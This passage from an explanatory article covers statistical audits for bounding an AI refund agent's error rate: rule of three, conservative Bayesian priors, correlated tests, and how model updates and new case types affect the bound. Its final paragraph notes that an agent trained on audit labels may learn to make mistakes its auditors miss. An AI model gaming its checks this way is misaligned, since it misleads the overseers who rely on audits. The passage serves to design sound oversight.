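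Testing and repair also had diminishing returns. In data from one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time to failure less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs prevent fewer failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Almost any audit would miss a fault like that, but a system with thousands of them would still fail fairly often.

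Computing has become far cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their 1993 paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very large numbers of tests. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the check that decides each test's result can be trusted. They also say that what a developer can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and that the 1993 paper is commonly misread as setting a fixed numerical limit for all software.

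If the grader passes 60% of the refund agent's mistakes, even a million simulated cases can't replace audits. More cases would only make the retailer more certain of the wrong error rate. Separately, the retailer can reduce the damage from rare mistakes, for example by requiring a person to approve large refunds or by setting a hard cap in the payment system, which limits the loss from a single refund whatever the agent does.

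### Starting from what the retailer already knows

A retailer usually has some evidence about an agent's error rate before testing it. It may have tested earlier versions or watched the agent work for another shop. Bayesian inference can use this evidence to set a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate, and then update the prior with the test results. But people can seldom justify a complete prior, and a careless choice can make the final upper limit far too low.

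Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence justifies, and the method then uses whichever prior is consistent with them and gives the least favourable result. Suppose earlier evidence justifies a probability θ that the agent's error rate is 0.1% or lower, and the retailer wants to show that it is no higher than 1%. The least favourable prior puts probability θ at exactly 0.1% and the rest just above 1%. After n clean audits, the retailer's confidence that the error rate is within 1% is

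θ × 0.999^n / (θ × 0.999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.99^n)

To reach 95% confidence, the retailer needs 479 clean audits if θ is 20%, 326 if it is 50%, and 173 if it is 80%. Strong earlier evidence therefore reduces the number of audits by over 40% compared with the rule of three, while weak evidence requires more audits than the rule does. But the retailer needs evidence to justify the 80%, and the calculation will be worthless if that figure rests only on trust in the vendor's pass rate.

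The choice of prior can matter even more for other claims. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many failure-free tests would justify a 99% chance that the next 46 uses of a program will all succeed. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 4,602 tests. When they kept only three intervals of that prior and assumed the worst within them, the number rose to between 39,000 and 47,000. The conservative method therefore shows how much of an apparently strong conclusion came from the prior, but it doesn't make very low failure rates easier to demonstrate.

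When mistakes may cluster, a long run of clean tests can lower confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who is 75% confident in a system before testing but suspects that its failures may cluster. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first and then falls, because a longer run makes it more plausible that the test cases were too easy or that the checker was missing failures.

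This result comes from the least favourable prior, so a long clean run isn't always suspicious. The decline doesn't occur if the assessor has good reason to think the system may contain no faults at all. But nobody could reasonably believe that about a language model agent, so a retailer with 5,000 clean audits in a row should probably check that its auditors still notice planted mistakes.

The audit record also needs to distinguish between kinds of mistake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied classifiers that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They found that a record that didn't distinguish the two could lead to overly optimistic claims, even when the assessor tried to use it cautiously. For refunds, the retailer should record whether each mistake was a wrong payment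 or a wrong refusal, and how much it cost. Salako and Muhammad's method assumes the labels are right, so it doesn't cover auditors who miss mistakes.

### What changes the limit after release

An audit limit holds for one agent handling one mix of cases. If the vendor updates the model, the old audits are evidence about the new version only as far as the retailer has reason to think it is no worse. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a developer who starts with no knowledge of how often its method works. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). If nine versions in a row have met the retailer's target, the tenth has a 10 in 11 chance, or about 91%, of meeting it too, assuming the tenth update is similar to the others.

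Old evidence also stops helping at some point. If the retailer is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, even perfect knowledge of the old version can't guarantee more than 80% confidence in the new one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a self-driving car example with the same 80% confidence and 69 million miles without a fatality in the old version. The new version still needs another 69 million miles to support the desired claim with 95% confidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a smaller example with 200 clean scenarios in the new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 84% to about 90%, and then the gain levels off.

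New kinds of cases can raise the limit even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the retailer has a 1% limit and starts selling gift cards, which make up 5% of next month's requests. The agent could get all of those wrong, so the overall limit rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, until auditors have checked some gift card refunds. Auditing a separate sample of these refunds is the way to lower the limit with the least work. If auditors check 60 and find no errors, the limit for gift cards falls to about 5%, and the overall limit falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 1.2%.

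Suppose an audit of 300 refunds finds three mistakes, the vendor trains the agent on them, and the agent then gets all 300 right. The retailer can't lower its upper limit on the error rate from 2.6% to 1% without testing new cases, because the agent was trained on the mistakes it had made in these. The retailer also can't assume that the training did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

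Salako and Muhammad describe a cautious rule for software, which is to keep the old failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. With the uniform prior in their example, one failure raises the total number of tests needed from 4,602 to 9,229. If the failure happened during the first 4,602 tests, the developer needs at least 4,627 more, so the rule is slightly stricter than starting again from zero. But retraining an agent can change its behaviour on cases unrelated to the repair, so the new agent may be worse than the old one. The retailer shouldn't count the old successes unless it has evidence that the new agent is no worse.

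If the vendor keeps training on audit labels, the auditors in effect become the verifier, and the agent may learn to make mistakes that they miss. Suppose their catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. A clean audit of 300 refunds then supports an upper limit of 2% instead of 1.25%. The retailer should therefore keep some auditors, and the records that only they check, out of training, and measure their catch rate again after each round.
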